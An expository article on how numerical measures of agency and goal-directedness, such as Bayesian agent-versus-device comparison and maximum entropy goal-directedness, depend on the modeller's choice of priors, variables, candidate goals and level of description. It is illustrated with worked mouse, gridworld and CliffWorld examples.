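# How Numerical Measures of Agency Depend on Priors, Variables and Level of Description

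## What do agency measures compute, and what must the modeller choose?

Agency is the capacity of a system to bring about outcomes that serve a goal. Almost all accounts attribute it to people and mice, and almost none to stones, but accounts differ on thermostats. An agency measure takes a model of a system, or a record of the system's behaviour, and calculates a number or a yes/no answer about its agency, its goals or its boundary. The modeller must first choose how to describe the system and which explanations of its behaviour to consider, and different choices can give different answers. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) call such a set of choices a reference frame and argue that every measurement of agency needs one.

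Researchers draw four kinds of conclusion, or verdict, from a measure. A verdict about agency concerns whether a system is an agent at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared agents with devices, which are systems described directly by an input-output rule, without reference to a goal. They moved a triangle around a small grid, and their calculation classed it as a device when it ran in circles and as an agent when it went straight to a magenta balloon. A verdict about goals identifies what the agent is pursuing, such as the magenta balloon rather than the red, green or blue one. A verdict about boundaries separates the agent from its surroundings. Abel and colleagues repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the environment depending on the activity. A verdict about abstraction concerns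 which level of detail suits the system. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, analysed a learning program with two parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates the reward each action will bring. Their detailed graph of the program contains two agents and their coarser graph contains one, and Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate.

### The intentional stance

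Several of these measures start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how someone should play against a chess computer too complicated to trace step by step. The player could in principle predict its moves from physics or from its program, but the practical method is to assume that it aims at checkmate, has certain information about the board, and picks the best move it can. The prediction is the same whether or not the machine really has beliefs. Dennett concluded that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict it, and he called the decision to adopt the stance pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself.

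Orseau and colleagues use three cases from Dennett's later work to show when the intentional stance is useful. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is parabolic, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. The stance works better for the neural network that picked moves for the Go program AlphaGo, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Animals are usually more like AlphaGo. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs. He thinks that physiology alone would not reveal what these behaviours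 have in common, but that the goal of getting food does.

### A mouse in a corridor

Dennett also predicted the movements of a mouse that could see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler mouse example, and the following version of it can be worked out by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. Cheese appears at the left or right end with equal probability, and the mouse sees it and moves left or right. S is the side where the cheese appears, D is the direction the mouse moves, and T is whether the mouse gets the cheese.

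A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This mouse's policy is set by two numbers, the chance that it moves right when the cheese is on the right and the chance that it moves right when the cheese is on the left. If the mouse never acts at random, it has four possible policies: always move toward the cheese, always move away from it, always move left, or always move right.

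A utility function represents a goal by assigning numbers to outcomes. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that moves at random has an expected utility of 0.

A causal model is a graph of variables, with arrows for direct influence, that predicts what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. In the corridor, arrows run from S to D, because the mouse looks before it moves, and from both S and D to T. If an experimenter pushes the mouse to the right on every trial, the model implies that the cheese will still appear on both sides, since no arrow runs from D to S, and that the mouse will get it half the time.

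A prior is the probability that the modeller gives to each hypothesis before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' rule turns it into a probability after the behaviour x:

P(H | x) = P(x | H) P(H) / [sum over all hypotheses H′ of P(x | H′) P(H′)]

Suppose the mouse either always goes to the cheese or moves at random, and each hypothesis has prior probability ½. The mouse then goes to the cheese three times in a row. This has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and ⅛ under the second, so the probability that the mouse always goes to the cheese is now ½ / (½ + 1/16) = 8/9.

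Coarse-graining means merging several detailed states, actions or time steps into one. For example, we could record only whether the mouse moved "toward" or "away" from the cheese, not whether it turned left or right. With this shorter record, we can't distinguish a mouse that always turns left from one that moves at random, because each goes toward the cheese on half the trials.

### The choices behind a number

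Nothing so far yields a score for the mouse. The modeller still has to settle six matters.

One choice the modeller must make is what to count as part of the system. For a trained mouse, the system might include or exclude the weeks of training that shaped it, and under some definitions this choice determines whether the system is an agent. Kenton and colleagues hold, roughly, that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If a heater is replaced with a cooler, the thermostat on the wall keeps switching as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap.

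The modeller must also choose which variables to include in the state. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) requires, among other things, that the state of the system leave some uncertainty about the agent's action. A mouse that always goes to the cheese fails this condition if the state includes the cheese's position, because that position determines its move. If the state leaves out the cheese's position, the mouse passes, because it goes left half the time and right half the time, which is one bit of uncertainty.

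The modeller must also decide how finely to divide the actions. For example, the modeller could split "left" and "right" into slow and fast versions, which gives four actions instead of two. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues propose, measures how much better than a uniform guess one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function to some degree. For a single decision, its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of actions, about 0.69 for two actions and 1.39 for four. If the utility function concerns only cheese, a mouse that always runs fast to the cheese scores 0.69 with either set of actions, which is only half the maximum when there are four.

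The modeller must also choose the candidate class, the set of utility functions to be tested against the system's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a similar mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese. If the class is too broad, every system counts as having a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and that a utility function equal to zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour because it ranks all actions equally.

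The modeller must give each hypothesis a prior, unless the measure doesn't need one, as with MEG. Orseau and colleagues assigned a probability of one half to agents and one half to devices, then split the agents' half equally among the four balloons.

Finally, the modeller must choose how to account for mistakes. If the model of a cheese-seeking mouse allows none, a single wrong turn has probability zero, and under Bayes' rule the hypothesis then keeps probability zero however often the mouse later succeeds. Orseau and colleagues let their agents take a best action with probability 1 − ε and spread the remaining ε evenly over the others. MacDermott and colleagues make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so mistakes that lose more expected utility are rarer, and a larger β means a more reliable agent. In the corridor, where there is only one wrong move,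 the two models can give the same probabilities. Both ε = 0.2 and β = ln 2 describe the mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. If there were a third direction with a different expected utility, the two models would usually give different probabilities of the mouse taking it.

### Units, scores and reversals

Changing one of these choices can affect a result in three different ways. The mildest is a change of units. Doubling every utility, from ±1 to ±2, describes the same preferences on another scale, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG stays the same. They contrast it with a naive score, which fixes β at 1 and takes the average log-probability of the mouse's moves. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, doubling the utilities shifts the naive score from −0.13 to −0.018. For a mouse that goes there 80% of the time, the score falls from −0.53 to −0.82. A uniform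 guess scores −0.69, so assuming a goal predicts this mouse's moves better than guessing on the first scale and worse on the second. This is a fault in the naive score, and a better formula removes it without requiring a different view of the mouse.

A change in scores can matter even when the ranking of systems stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues measured policies that acted increasingly at random in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the top edge. Measured against the environment's own reward, MEG fell from 2.4 at 10% random actions to 0.20 at 50%. When the procedure could search for the best-fitting utility function, MEG fell from 26.1 to 2.9. Both versions ranked the policies in the same order up to 70% random actions, so within that range the choice of version doesn't affect claims that one policy is more goal-directed than another. It may affect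 claims that depend on a threshold. If a system needed a score above 2 to count as an agent, one of the nine policies would qualify using the environment's reward and five would qualify using the wider search.

In a reversal, the verdict changes to its opposite. Kenton and colleagues look for agents using mechanism variables, which represent the rules that set the values of other variables. An experimenter can change one of these rules and see whether the system adapts. MacDermott and colleagues drew the corridor mouse with and without mechanism variables. The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent only in the version that includes them, although the two versions are essentially the same causal model. These results conflict about whether the mouse is an agent, or at least about what anyone may conclude about it.

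A researcher with a new definition of agency typically tries it in a small computational experiment, such as a grid or a corridor, and checks whether the output looks sensible. But the output may reflect the definition, the system or the set-up, and the researcher can't tell which from a single run. Comparing runs that differ in only one of these can separate them. The triangle that circles and the triangle that heads for a balloon went through the same calculation, so the difference in verdict comes from their paths. Switching between the two drawings of the mouse leaves MEG unchanged but reverses the verdict of Kenton and colleagues' algorithm, and that difference comes from the definitions.

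Orseau and colleagues also report a case where the result depended on the set-up. Their triangle headed toward one balloon, then turned round before reaching it and went to another. When the candidate agents had to keep one goal throughout, the device hypothesis predicted the path better, by a factor of roughly a trillion. When they could switch goals along the way, the agent hypothesis predicted it better, by a factor of several hundred trillion. The path and the rule for comparing agents with devices were the same both times. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the calculation classed it as a device. The only goals included were the four balloons, so the calculation could not have detected a goal of avoiding walls, though the researchers acknowledge that one might be tempted to attribute that goal to the triangle. The classification shows only that a reactive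 rule predicted the path better than those four goals did.

The environment can also hide agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that behaviour alone is a poor guide, because outside conditions may stop a system from doing what it otherwise could. If a pane of glass on each side kept the mouse from moving, the record of its movements would match that of a stone.

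## How far does the prior decide between agent and device?

Orseau and colleagues use several priors to compare agents and devices. The most visible one gives the two hypotheses equal weight. The modeller must also divide the agents' half among possible goals and the devices' half among possible reaction rules, and these divisions can affect the result much more than the equal split.

### From a path to a probability

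The method uses mixtures. A mixture is an average of the predictions of many hypotheses, weighted by their priors. On the device side, each hypothesis d is a rule that gives the probability of every action, depending on what the system has sensed and done so far. If rule d has prior weight w_d, the device mixture gives a series of actions y, in response to inputs x, the probability

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

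On the agent side, each hypothesis is a utility function u. The method works out which actions are best for u in each position, and then defines a policy π_u that takes a best action most of the time. The agent mixture is

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Each mixture has prior probability ½, so the halves cancel in Bayes' rule:

P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the gridworld, the triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four stationary balloons. A device senses only what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of four colours) and remembers only its last action. There are therefore 6 × 4 = 24 contexts, and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ ways to assign one action to each. The device mixture also includes rules that act partly at random. It predicts the triangle's next action from what the triangle did before in the same context. In a new context every action has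 probability ¼, and if the triangle has taken the same action all k times it has been in a context, that action has probability (k + 1)/(k + 4).

Among the agents, each of the four balloon goals has weight ¼. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of the error rate ε from 0 to 1. If every position has a single best action, this averaging also amounts to learning. The first action is the best one with probability ½, and after k best actions in a row, the next is the best one with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2).

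Suppose that the triangle moves right ten times through the empty cells of a corridor, with a magenta balloon further ahead and the other three balloons behind. The device mixture gives this path a probability of ¼ × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286. An agent that wants the magenta balloon would take the path with probability ½ × ⅔ × … × 10/11 = 1/11. Since this goal has a quarter of the agents' weight, the agent mixture gives the path a probability of about 1/44. The other goals add almost nothing, because all ten moves would be mistakes for an agent with any of those goals. The path is therefore 286/44 = 6.5 times as probable under the agent mixture, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 87%.

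### What the paths scored

Orseau and colleagues score each mixture by its negative log likelihood, −ln of the probability it gave to the path. A lower score means a better prediction. Scores are in nats, and a lead of one nat means the path was e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under the better mixture. In the corridor, the device mixture scores 5.66 and the agent mixture 3.78. The scores for the triangle's actual paths were as follows.

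| Path | Devices | Agents | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Devices, by 19.47 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 26.09 | 43.33 | Devices, by 17.24 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agents, by 6.85 |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agents, by 11.49 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Devices, by 2.47 |

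The circling score is easy to approximate. If the triangle goes round a block of four empty cells for 25 steps, it meets one context seven times and three others six times each, and always takes the same action in each context. The formula for devices then gives 18.08, close to the reported 18.01. Guessing uniformly among four actions would score 25 × ln 4 = 34.66, so the devices predict the circling far better than chance, while the agents do slightly worse.

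The roundabout route favours agency more than the straight one does, although the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the detours. The method measures how much better the goals predict the path than the reaction rules do, not how skilfully the system pursues its goal. A long path can contain more evidence for that comparison than a short one, even if it is less efficient.

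The calculation gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, but neither mixture explains the path. A uniform guess would score 138.63, which is better than either. The two probabilities must add up to 100% because the calculation assumes that every path comes from an agent or a device. If the modeller added uniform guessing as a third hypothesis and gave all three equal priors, uniform guessing would end with a probability of about 95% and the devices with about 5%. The device mixture already includes a device that acts at random, but that device shares the mixture's prior with all the others.

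### A change of goal

The reversal described earlier came from the scores on the path where the triangle changed balloons. The devices scored 64.49, agents that had to keep a single goal scored 92.14, and agents that could change goals scored 30.30.

The calculation that allowed changes uses a switching prior, which covers every possible sequence of goals. After step t, it keeps the current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws again from the four goals. Changes of goal therefore become less likely as the path goes on. Each one adds about ln(t + 1) + ln 4 to the score, or 4.8 nats at step 30. That is a small cost compared with treating half the journey as a long series of mistakes, and allowing switches improved the agents' score by 61.84 nats in total. (Orseau and colleagues also replaced the average over all error rates with an average over 50 fixed values, since the original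 average didn't work well with switching.)

The modeller would have to replace the equal split with prior odds above roughly a trillion to one in favour of agency to produce the same reversal, because single-goal agents trailed the devices by 27.66 nats. In this case, the assumption about how agents' goals change over time matters far more than the prior probability that the triangle is an agent.

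Orseau and colleagues had a reason to use the switching prior apart from the result it gave, since earlier research had found that people often change goals partway through a path. They also report that switching made little difference on the other paths, and if a path needs no switches, the prior adds at most ln(t + 1) to the agents' score. A modeller could therefore use the switching prior from the start without classifying every device as an agent. The comparison is still somewhat uneven, because the devices could not switch rules. A device that could change its reaction rule halfway might have scored better than 64.49, but Orseau and colleagues did not try this.

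The switching calculation also shows that a goal can stay uncertain for much of a path. Between steps 3 and 19, the triangle seemed to be heading for a balloon other than the magenta one, but the path didn't yet show which. Its target was unclear again after it turned away from the blue balloon, and the green balloon became clearly the most likely target only after the triangle passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

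### How much would reverse the straight path?

The straight path to the magenta balloon is the simplest case of apparent purpose, and its lead of 6.85 nats, or 9.9 bits, makes it about 944 times as probable under the agent mixture. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, class any ratio above 150 as very strong evidence. They also give the rule that connects it to the prior:

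posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Orseau and colleagues did not test how much the priors would have to change to reverse this verdict, but we can calculate it from their two scores. If the prior odds were 944 to 1 against agency, the posterior probability of agency would be one half. An observer who began with a 1% probability that the triangle was an agent would still end at about 90%. One who began below about 0.1% would conclude that it was probably a device. A prior that low isn't absurd for someone who mostly watches inanimate things like leaves and dust, but it is a strong opinion about a triangle in an experiment.

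The verdict can also reverse while the two sides keep equal weight. Suppose the modeller adds new goals that explain nothing about the path and divides the agents' half of the prior equally among all the goals, old and new. With N goals instead of four, the agent mixture's probability falls by a factor of N/4. Its lead on the straight path disappears when N/4 = 944, at about 3,800 goals. In the ten-move corridor, 26 goals are enough, because 11 × 26 = 286. If the prior odds are also 10 to 1 against agency, about 380 goals would cancel the lead on the straight path.

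A list of 3,800 goals is easy to produce, since a grid with 62 open cells has 3,782 goals of the form "visit this cell, then that one". Some of these would predict the path well, because they name a cell on the triangle's route and then the magenta balloon. If the magenta balloon is the only one of the original four goals that fits the path, the agents stay ahead as long as more than about one in 3,800 goals fits as well as it does.

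The modeller could also favour simple goals instead of weighting all goals equally, commonly by halving a goal's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. The magenta goal's weight of ¼ in the original calculation corresponds to two bits, and its description could be nearly twelve bits long before the lead disappeared. The language of description determines whether "reach the magenta balloon" takes more or less than twelve bits. A language with a word for balloons needs fewer bits than one that has to specify the arrangement of coloured pixels.

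### Why broad hypotheses pay a penalty

Useless goals hurt the agents because of how Bayesian comparison treats a hypothesis with many versions. As Kass and Raftery explain, it averages the probability of the data over all the versions, using the prior as weights, and doesn't simply take the version that fits best. If θ stands for the unknown details of hypothesis H, and D for the data, the quantity is

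P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | θ, H) π(θ | H) dθ

where π(θ | H) is the prior for those details. A hypothesis that can accommodate many different results must spread its probability among them, so it gives less to the result that actually occurs.

This penalty is useful when the class of goals is very broad. Suppose the modeller included a separate goal for each of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible series of ten moves, which rewarded the triangle for every move that matched the series. Whatever path the triangle took, one of these goals would fit it perfectly. But the mixture of all the goals would give every path a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, the same as a uniform guess, so the agent hypothesis would gain nothing from having a goal for every path. MEG has no such penalty when it searches a class of utility functions, because it uses the best-fitting one instead of an average.

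However, a modeller can defeat a hypothesis by making it too vague. Kass and Raftery call this Bartlett's paradox. A researcher who tries to be neutral by giving an unknown quantity a very wide prior will force the result towards the simpler hypothesis. Similarly, a modeller who wants to be fair to agents might give equal weight to every goal they can think of, and so make it nearly impossible for the result to favour the agent hypothesis.

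The prior over the error rate ε also affects the result. Averaging over all values from 0 to 1 includes agents that nearly always avoid their own goal. If the modeller instead spreads the prior evenly over error rates below one in ten, the probability of the ten-move corridor under the magenta agent rises from 1/11 to 0.62. The odds in favour of agency rise from 6.5 to about 45, with the same goals and the same path.

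Widening the set of devices can also lower the probability it gives to a path. Suppose the ten-move corridor has a bend, so that the triangle moves right five times, meets a wall, and moves up five times. The agent mixture still gives the path a probability of about 1/44. The devices must now learn three responses: to an empty cell when moving right, to a wall when moving right, and to an empty cell when moving up. They give the path a probability of 1/56 × ¼ × 1/35 = 1/7,840, so the odds in favour of an agent are about 178 to 1. But if the modeller describes actions relative to the direction of travel, the devices need only learn "go forward when the way is clear" and "turn left at a wall". Their probability for the path is then 1/220 × ¼ = 1/880, and the odds fall to 20 to 1. The second set of devices is narrower because it leaves out rules that treat up and right differently, which this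 path does not need.

Kass and Raftery regard the penalty as a strength and say the Bayes factor works like an automatic Occam's razor. They cite a proof that when the Bayes factor wrongly favours the simpler of two statistical models, the two are so close that the simpler one predicts just as well. But that proof concerns standard families of statistical models. It doesn't show that four balloons are the right set of goals, or that 24 contexts are the right set of reaction rules. Kass and Raftery also warn that priors matter more when comparing hypotheses than when estimating a quantity, where a fairly large sample makes the effect of the prior small.

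They advise recalculating with different priors. In one of their examples, researchers compared two explanations of why people make mistakes when querying a database, and found a Bayes factor of about 8. The researchers then tried roughly ten million alternative priors. The lowest Bayes factor among the priors they considered reasonable was 3, so they concluded that there was some, but not strong, evidence for the favoured explanation. A comparable test for the straight path would vary the goals, the error rates and the devices' rules together, as well as the equal split.

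### Goals in a cellular automaton

In the gridworld, the modeller already knows that the triangle is the system and that its moves are its actions. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies Bayes' rule where nobody has marked out the agents. Preference utilitarianism is the ethical view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, added together. To apply it to a purely physical world, we first have to find out which parts have preferences and what those preferences are.

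Oesterheld's model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells whose values change at each time step according to a fixed rule. A structure is a pattern of values on a finite group of cells. For a structure str that exists at time step i, he defines the probability that it has the utility function u as

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) P(u) / P(str@i)

The term P(str@i | u) is the probability that someone roughly rational who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put this structure there. Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this structure" and "someone chose this structure to maximise u" as the same hypothesis, because the second describes a process that could have produced the data. He doesn't claim that such a chooser exists, or that the structure has real intentions beyond its physical make-up.

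This approach also penalises breadth, but it penalises goals that too many structures would serve. Entropy, roughly the amount of disorder, increases almost everywhere, whatever structure is present. Someone who wanted more entropy could have chosen nearly any structure, so the probability that they would choose any particular one is small. Rising entropy around a structure is therefore little evidence that the structure "wants" entropy to rise.

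Oesterheld relies on the prior P(u) to deal with the opposite problem, a goal tailored to one structure. He suggests a simplicity prior, which gives less weight to utility functions that take longer to describe. He gives no worked example, but a small one shows how the two terms interact. Four cells that are each on or off can form 16 structures. A constant utility function gives no reason to prefer any of them, so the observed structure has probability 1/16. Under a utility function that rewards only that structure, the structure's probability is close to 1. With equal priors, the tailored goal would therefore be about 16 times as probable as the constant one. But if the tailored goal takes four more bits to describe, one for each cell, the simplicity prior gives it 1/16 as much weight, and the two goals are about equally probable.

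Oesterheld uses constant utility functions as the alternative to goals, where Orseau and colleagues use devices. Oesterheld intends meaningless structures to have a high probability only of "not caring" about anything, so that they don't affect the ethical calculation. But a constant utility function is a weaker alternative than the device mixture because, much like a uniform guess, it predicts nothing in particular. On the circling path, a uniform guess would score 34.66, while the devices scored 18.01 (lower is better). A goal that scored 25 would have predicted the circling much better than the guess but worse than the devices. A regular but purposeless pattern can therefore seem to have a goal if the modeller includes no purposeless explanation for its regularity.

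In Oesterheld's theory, the priors also affect how much each structure's preferences count ethically. He defines the welfare of a structure in a history h of the whole world as Σ_u P(u | str@i) u(h), and sums this over all structures and time steps. He acknowledges that P(u) and P(str@i) are "ultimately subjective", and that the term for rational choice depends on an unsettled debate in decision theory. He also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. This is difficult to check, because the sums can't be computed even for a simulated automaton.

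Oesterheld assumes that the possible utility functions are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities for a given structure add up to one. He mentions an alternative in which goals are like diseases in a medical diagnosis, where a patient can have several or none and each has its own probability of being present. Adding thousands of useless goals to the list then need not reduce the prior weight of the goal of reaching the magenta balloon.

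## How does the set of candidate goals change the score?

MEG uses the best-fitting goal in the candidate class instead of an average, so adding goals can raise the score but never lower it. The score depends on which goals the modeller allows and what kinds of mistakes the modeller expects a system with a goal to make.

### The score for a single goal

To calculate MEG for a known utility function U, the modeller first works out how a system pursuing U would behave at each level of competence. Many policies can have the same expected utility. MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random of them, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. For a single decision, this gives the policy

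π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where s is what the system observes and d is its action. If β is 0, the system acts at random. MEG compares the best-fitting of these policies with a uniform guess:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π_β(D | s_D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ]

The sum runs over all the system's decisions, n_D is the number of actions available at decision D, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

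With utilities of +1 and −1, the model gives the corridor mouse a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β) of going to the cheese. If the mouse goes there 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, because the model's probability is then exactly 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite and the average log-probability is 0, so MEG reaches its maximum of 0.69.

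MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A score of 0.19 means that a typical trial is about 1.2 times as likely under the cheese goal as under random choice, and ten trials together are about 7 times as likely. The comparison is always with uniform guessing, so the score is not evidence for the goal over a reaction rule like those the gridworld devices follow.

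Doubling the utilities leaves the score unchanged because the best β is then half as large. The proof also covers multiplication by a negative number, which turns a goal into its opposite. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time therefore also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, with β = −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random, but they leave it out for simplicity.

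MEG is never below 0, and a system that acts uniformly at random always scores 0. The highest possible score is the sum of ln n_D over all the decisions. A policy reaches it if it is the only optimal policy for U, or the only worst one.

A system also scores 0 for any goal that it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard object to this with the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where every behaviour scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. Since 0 is then also the highest available score, they argue that all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. But whatever other behaviours score, a score of 0 means that assuming the mouse wants cheese doesn't help to predict what it does.

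### Why a narrower goal scores higher

When the modeller doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the highest score in the candidate class 𝒰:

MEG_𝒰(π) = max over U in 𝒰 of MEG_U(π)

Suppose the class for the corridor example contains every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. Ignoring scale, there are three: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers missing it, or doesn't care. The first two give the same score and indifference gives 0, so the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time still scores 0.19.

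Adding a candidate goal can raise the score. Suppose a mouse faces four doors and always takes the nearest, and the only candidate goal is getting cheese. If only the nearest door leads to cheese, this goal predicts the choice with certainty, and MEG is ln 4 = 1.39. If the nearest door and one other lead to cheese, the goal predicts each with probability ½, and MEG is ln 2 = 0.69. With three doors it is ln(4/3) = 0.29, and with all four it is 0. The mouse makes the same choice each time, but cheese becomes easier to get, so getting it is weaker evidence that the mouse wanted it. If the set also includes the goal "go through the nearest door", MEG is 1.39 in every case.

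MacDermott and colleagues found a similar pattern in CliffWorld. The agent starts in the top left corner and heads for a goal in the top right. Wind pushes it one extra square upward 30% of the time. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and the back column, and calculated an optimal policy for each version. They then measured MEG with the reward they had used, and again with the best utility function over squares that a small neural network could find among those it could represent.

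| Length of goal region | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

These scores are much larger than the mouse's because they add up over many decisions. With the environment's reward, the score falls by more than half as the goal grows to three squares. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is less of a sign of deliberate optimisation. (This doesn't explain the small rise from three squares to four.)

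The scores for the best utility function found stay between 32 and 36. The optimal policy heads for the nearest part of the goal even when the goal is four squares long, so a utility function that rewards only the nearest squares predicts the policy's path better than the reward used to produce the policy. MacDermott and colleagues knew that they had optimised the policy for all four squares, but someone who had only the policy and took the highest-scoring utility function as its goal would conclude that the goal included only some of them.

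Rajcic and Søgaard ask how a measure could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it in less than a given number of minutes. MEG tends to give the narrower goal a higher score whenever the behaviour fits it. A strong player who cares only about winning might win every match within an hour, which is harder to do by accident than just winning. MEG would then give a higher score to winning within an hour, even though the player doesn't have that goal.

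In the table, the best utility function found with one goal square scored 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the environment's reward. If the class includes that reward, the class's maximum is at least 37.8. A network with 256 hidden units should be able to represent the rewards of 40 squares at least approximately, so the search probably stopped too early. MacDermott and colleagues warn that training a neural network may end at a local optimum. The scores in the right-hand column are therefore lower bounds. A low score could mean that the system isn't goal-directed toward anything in the class, or that the search missed the right utility function.

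### When every policy has a goal

If the set of candidate goals is broad enough, nearly any system can get a high score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal for some reward function. For example, the reward can be 0 for each action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. If the policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation, it is the only optimal policy for this reward and so gets the highest possible MEG.

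In the corridor example, a mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, so it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. If the class of candidate goals contains every utility function that depends on where the cheese is and which way the mouse moves, one of them rewards turning left, and the same mouse scores 0.69. Mice that always turn right, always go to the cheese or always avoid it also score 0.69. A mouse that turns left 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to the cheese 80% of the time. With this class, MEG measures only how predictable the mouse's moves are once we know where the cheese is.

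MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs would therefore tell us little. They avoid the problem by leaving the system's actions out of the target variables, the variables its goal may concern. In CliffWorld, the utility functions depend on squares, not moves. The modeller must still choose the targets, and some targets can still give information about the actions. The end of the corridor that the mouse reaches shows which way it turned, so a mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 again if its goal may concern its final position. Leaving out actions can also exclude real goals, such as a dancer's goal of making a particular movement.

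### Penalising complicated goals

MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as another remedy. A reward that lists the right action for every situation is usually much longer than "get the cheese". The forum post *Goals and short descriptions* takes this approach. It notes that any policy can be written as the result of training on some specially constructed reward, and proposes that goal-directed policies are those with short descriptions. Most lookup tables, which list an action for every observation, can't be shortened.

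But a short description isn't enough, because "always turn left" is also short. A better test compares the length of the goal with the length of the policy it explains. For AlphaGo's neural network, "win at Go" is far shorter than the list of weights. For the mouse that always turns left, no goal is much shorter than the rule itself. A goal that just lists the policy's actions is about as long as the policy, so it explains nothing.

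The modeller also has to decide how strongly to penalise complex goals. Under the simplicity prior described earlier, a goal u whose description takes ℓ(u) bits has a weight of 2^−ℓ(u). Orseau and colleagues noticed that this can be too weak when the devices' weights also depend on how long the devices take to compute. The method does not penalise the agent hypothesis for the computation needed to find an agent's best actions, so redescribing a device as an agent can reduce its total penalty. Everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a stronger penalty on goals, for example 2^−2ℓ(u). The theory does not require the 2 in this exponent, but the choice can matter a great deal. For a goal ten bits long, it lowers the prior weight by a further factor of 1,024, which would be enough to cancel the 944-to-1 lead that the agents had on the straight path to the magenta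 balloon.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) reduce the influence of contrived goals by drawing reward functions at random instead of searching for the one that best fits the policy. They consider the probability of producing a given policy by drawing a reward function and finding a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. The score is this probability divided by the policy's probability when policies are drawn uniformly at random. A policy scores well if it is optimal for many reward functions, so a single one made to fit it has little effect.

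The same policy can score differently depending on how the modeller draws the rewards. The corridor mouse has four deterministic policies, each with a probability of ¼ in a uniform draw. If the modeller draws an independent random reward for each combination of cheese position and move, each policy is optimal a quarter of the time and scores 1. If the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, always going to the cheese and always avoiding it are each optimal half the time and score 2, while always turning left and always turning right score 0.

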